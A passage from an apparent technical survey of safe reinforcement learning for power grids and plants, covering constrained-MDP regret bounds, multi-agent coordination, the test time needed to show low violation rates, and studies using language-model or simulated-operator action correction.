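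Still, when Bura and colleagues ran this algorithm, its caution led it to keep choosing the known policy for long stretches. Their own method, DOPE, is pessimistic about cost but optimistic about the reward and how the system responds, which gives the agent more reason to explore. In their experiments, DOPE learned faster than the earlier zero-violation methods. An algorithm that was free to violate the limit learned fastest, but exceeded it significantly.

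*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) also plots regret (lost reward) and violations together, for a simulated media streaming service. DOPE relied on its safe policy "for too long", and its regret grew almost linearly for a very large number of episodes. The other method learned much faster, but a few of its first policies broke the limit.

These experiments are far from the scale of a grid. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) compares DOPE with an improved version on a system with three states. Neither caused a violation, and the improved version lost less reward. However, the test lasted 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, which would take 57 years at five minutes a step.

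A better approach, according to Zuo and Stradi, is to look for safety before reward. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with more room below the limit, mixing in the known policy to stay safe. It then uses the policy it has found as the new starting point. If $m$ is the initial margin and $\zeta$ the largest margin that any policy can achieve, regret grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{m\,\zeta} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{K}}{m}$$

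With a million episodes, $m = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, the new expression equals 2,200 and the old one 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do substantially better in general. The equivalent on a feeder would be to learn how to keep voltages well inside the band before learning how to save reactive power.

### The price of a safe final policy

Other results concern only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes an agent needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward:

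| Requirement on the final policy | Episodes needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| May exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$ | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| May not exceed the limit at all | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

If small violations are acceptable, learning with a safety limit is as fast as learning without one. A strict limit multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the limit. With 24 hourly steps, the factor is 144 for a margin of 2 and 576 for a margin of 1.

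The factor comes from the safety margin $\Delta$ that the agent must add to allow for errors in its cost estimates. The agent can lower its cost by $\Delta$ if it follows the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, which loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent can use a margin no larger than $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Its cost estimates must be accurate to within this margin, which takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

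Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, found the same contrast for agents that learn in a simulator, and proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\zeta^2$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for systems that run continuously, as a grid does. A strict limit on the final policy therefore increases the number of samples needed, even if violations during learning do not matter.

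### Several agents

Much less is known about how this works with several agents. One could treat them as a single agent that chooses the joint action, but then $A$ is the number of joint actions. For the three agents on the 14-bus transmission grid, that number is almost 300,000 instead of 205.

The agents would also have to make the same random choice between the known policy and the new one. Suppose the known policy of the toy feeder sets the inverters to (1, 0) and the new one sets them to (0, 1). Both policies give a safe voltage of 1.045 p.u. If each inverter independently chooses between the policies each day with equal probability, the feeder runs at (1, 1) on a quarter of days, and the voltage reaches 1.06 p.u. Sending both inverters the same random signal once a day would prevent this.

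The multiplier method can fail for a similar reason, as Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) show in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The reward is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if their choices differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5.

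A single controller would alternate between the two matching pairs, for an average reward of 3.5. Agents that choose independently can average at most 3.09, by each choosing action 2 about 71% of the time, but no multiplier leads them to this policy. If the multiplier is below 1, they do best by both always choosing action 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost. If it is above 1, they do best by both always choosing action 1. At exactly 1, these two outcomes score the same, so training may settle on the unsafe one.

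Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts from a safe joint policy and changes one agent's policy at a time. It finds a joint policy that no agent can noticeably improve alone, but this may be worse than the best joint policy. In the example, it could stop with both agents choosing 1. With a simulator, the number of samples grows as $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$. With safe exploration, which requires further assumptions, it grows as $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5 c^2)$, where $c$ is at most $\zeta$. For $H = 10$ steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give at least 10,000 times as many samples for safe exploration. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

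For two agents with opposed interests, *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that regret and violations both grow at most on the order of $\sqrt{K}$. None of these proofs covers multiple neural-network agents controlling a real distribution feeder together.

### How long it takes to show that a controller is safe

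Even after the agents have learned a safe policy, it takes time to show that it is safe. If violations occur independently with probability $p$ per step, the chance of seeing none in $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, an engineer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, the test has to run for about 30,000 steps without a violation, or 104 days at five minutes a step. If one violation occurs, the test has to last about 47,400 steps, or 165 days. Even a controller that violates the limit half as often as permitted has only a 22% chance of getting through the 104 days without a violation.

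Testing can take much longer than learning. Google's server-floor controller learned its model from 360 steps of 30 seconds, or three hours of data, but testing it for 30,000 steps would take more than ten days.

An agent that updates its policy every night collects only 288 steps with each version, enough to show that the violation rate is below about 1%. Violations on a feeder tend to cluster on sunny afternoons, so 104 days of testing in winter are weak evidence about the summer. Testing the same policy on ten similar feeders at once would cut the time to about ten days, but would cover even less variety in the weather. Testing is impractical for rarer events. To show that a controller causes at most one blackout in ten years, a grid would have to run for 30 years without one, so such a claim has to rest on a model or a proof.

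### Relaxing hard limits on a transmission grid

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, argue that hard limits heavily restrict exploration. A hard limit, like the Boolean cost for solar inverters, does not reward partial progress. They replace the limits with a cost based on the share of buses outside their voltage band and the share of overloaded lines, weighted by a multiplier.

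They also use a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to improve the training data. Every 200 training steps, the model receives descriptions of situations in which the agent's action earned a low reward, and proposes a different connection. The simulator tries the proposal from the same starting state, and the result is stored alongside the original in the agent's records.

A single agent trained for 10,000 steps on each of two Grid2Op grids. SAC is the standard learning algorithm on which the method builds:

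| Grid | Method | Steps survived | Steps with an overload | Steps with a voltage violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 buses | SAC | 518 | 2.49% | 7.07% |
| | SAC with physics-based corrections | 514 | 0.45% | 3.99% |
| | Language model, no safety cost | 619 | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| | The same with a safety cost | 684 | 1.50% | 3.67% |
| | Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 buses | SAC | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
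| | SAC with physics-based corrections | 69 | 0.94% | 4.98% |
| | Language model, no safety cost | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| | The same with a safety cost | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| | Full method | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

Adding the safety cost lengthened survival on both grids, but violations rose slightly on the smaller one. The physics-based corrections cut overloads quickly at the start of training, but the agent then stopped improving. This fits the idea that a fixed rule can speed up early learning but limit the final policy. However, no agent in the comparison trained under hard limits, so the experiment does not test the argument for relaxing them. The reported survival of 1,028 steps on the smaller grid also exceeds the published test length of 864 steps.

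The full method learned more from each step, but training took 35 hours instead of 5. The method also doesn't protect the grid during learning. The agent carries out the bad action first, and trying the language model's alternative then means returning to the earlier state, which is possible only in a simulator. Zhang, Shen and colleagues plot violation rates during training but don't give totals. The rates fell sooner with the full method.

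### Learning from actions that the grid never carries out

In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, the "human" is a program that imitates an operator and intervenes before the agent acts. It previews each action in a power-flow simulation of a 13-bus feeder. If a voltage would leave the permitted band, the program tries switching capacitor banks, then adjusts the batteries' reactive power, and finally their active power.

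The agent stores both the corrected action and the rejected one, with a lower reward for the rejected one. It can therefore learn from an unsafe action without applying it to the feeder, which avoids the loss of information that a safety layer can cause.

During training, violations quickly fell to almost zero, while SAC continued to cause some, with or without a multiplier. The protected agent's reward settled slightly lower. The study then tested the policies without corrections, in 50 episodes of 24 steps:

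| Training method | Voltages outside the band | Power loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.49% | 5.0 kW |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.41% | 5.4 kW |
| Correction by fixed rules | 0.36% | 5.6 kW |
| Simulated human guidance with a multiplier | 0% | 4.4 kW |

In this study, the safeguard reduced reward slightly during training but improved the finished controller. There were no violations in 1,200 steps, but that is only enough to conclude that the violation rate is probably below 1 in 400, and the largest deviation was 0.049 p.u., barely inside the limit. The preview also had a perfect model of the feeder, because it used the same simulator as the training. As in the study with the language model, there was only one agent, and the violations during training appear only as curves.

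### The eight cases compared

The table describes the main systems in each of the eight cases. "Not measured" in the last column means that no experiment compared learning speed with and without the safeguard.

| Case | Place of learning | Strength of the promise | Knowledge required | Violations during learning | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar inverters with a multiplier | Simulator | Average cost within its limit, if training succeeds | Voltage measurements | No totals reported | Not measured |
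| Microgrids | Simulator | Expected cost within its limit at each update, approximately | Line data and network-wide measurements | None in the plotted examples; no totals reported | Not measured |
| Action correction on a feeder | Simulator | Every step, if the prediction is right | Voltage predictor or network model | Close to zero in two studies | Faster in some tests; worse final cost in one |
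| Stable voltage controllers | Simulator | Voltages settle, but may cross the limits | Bounds on how voltages respond | 0.9 minutes a day outside the band in one study | Not measured |
| Transmission grid | Simulator | None from multipliers; a few steps ahead from filters | Grid simulator, for filters | No totals reported | Idle rule helped single agents and hindered several |
| Plants with precomputed shields | Simulator | Every step, if the model is right | Worst-case model of the plant | None, by proof | Faster in small tests |
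| Data-centre cooling | Live equipment | Certain for settings; predicted for temperatures | Past operating ranges or records | Not counted at Google; similar to the old controller in two buildings | Not measured |
| Gas and chemical plants | Simulator | Fixed limits and interlocks on the real plant | Design data for a simulator | Not reported for the simulator; no learning on the plant | Not measured |

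The missing comparison of learning speed with and without safeguards is unlikely to be made on live equipment, because an operator would have to let an unprotected agent learn on a working plant. Researchers will have to measure the effect on speed in simulators.
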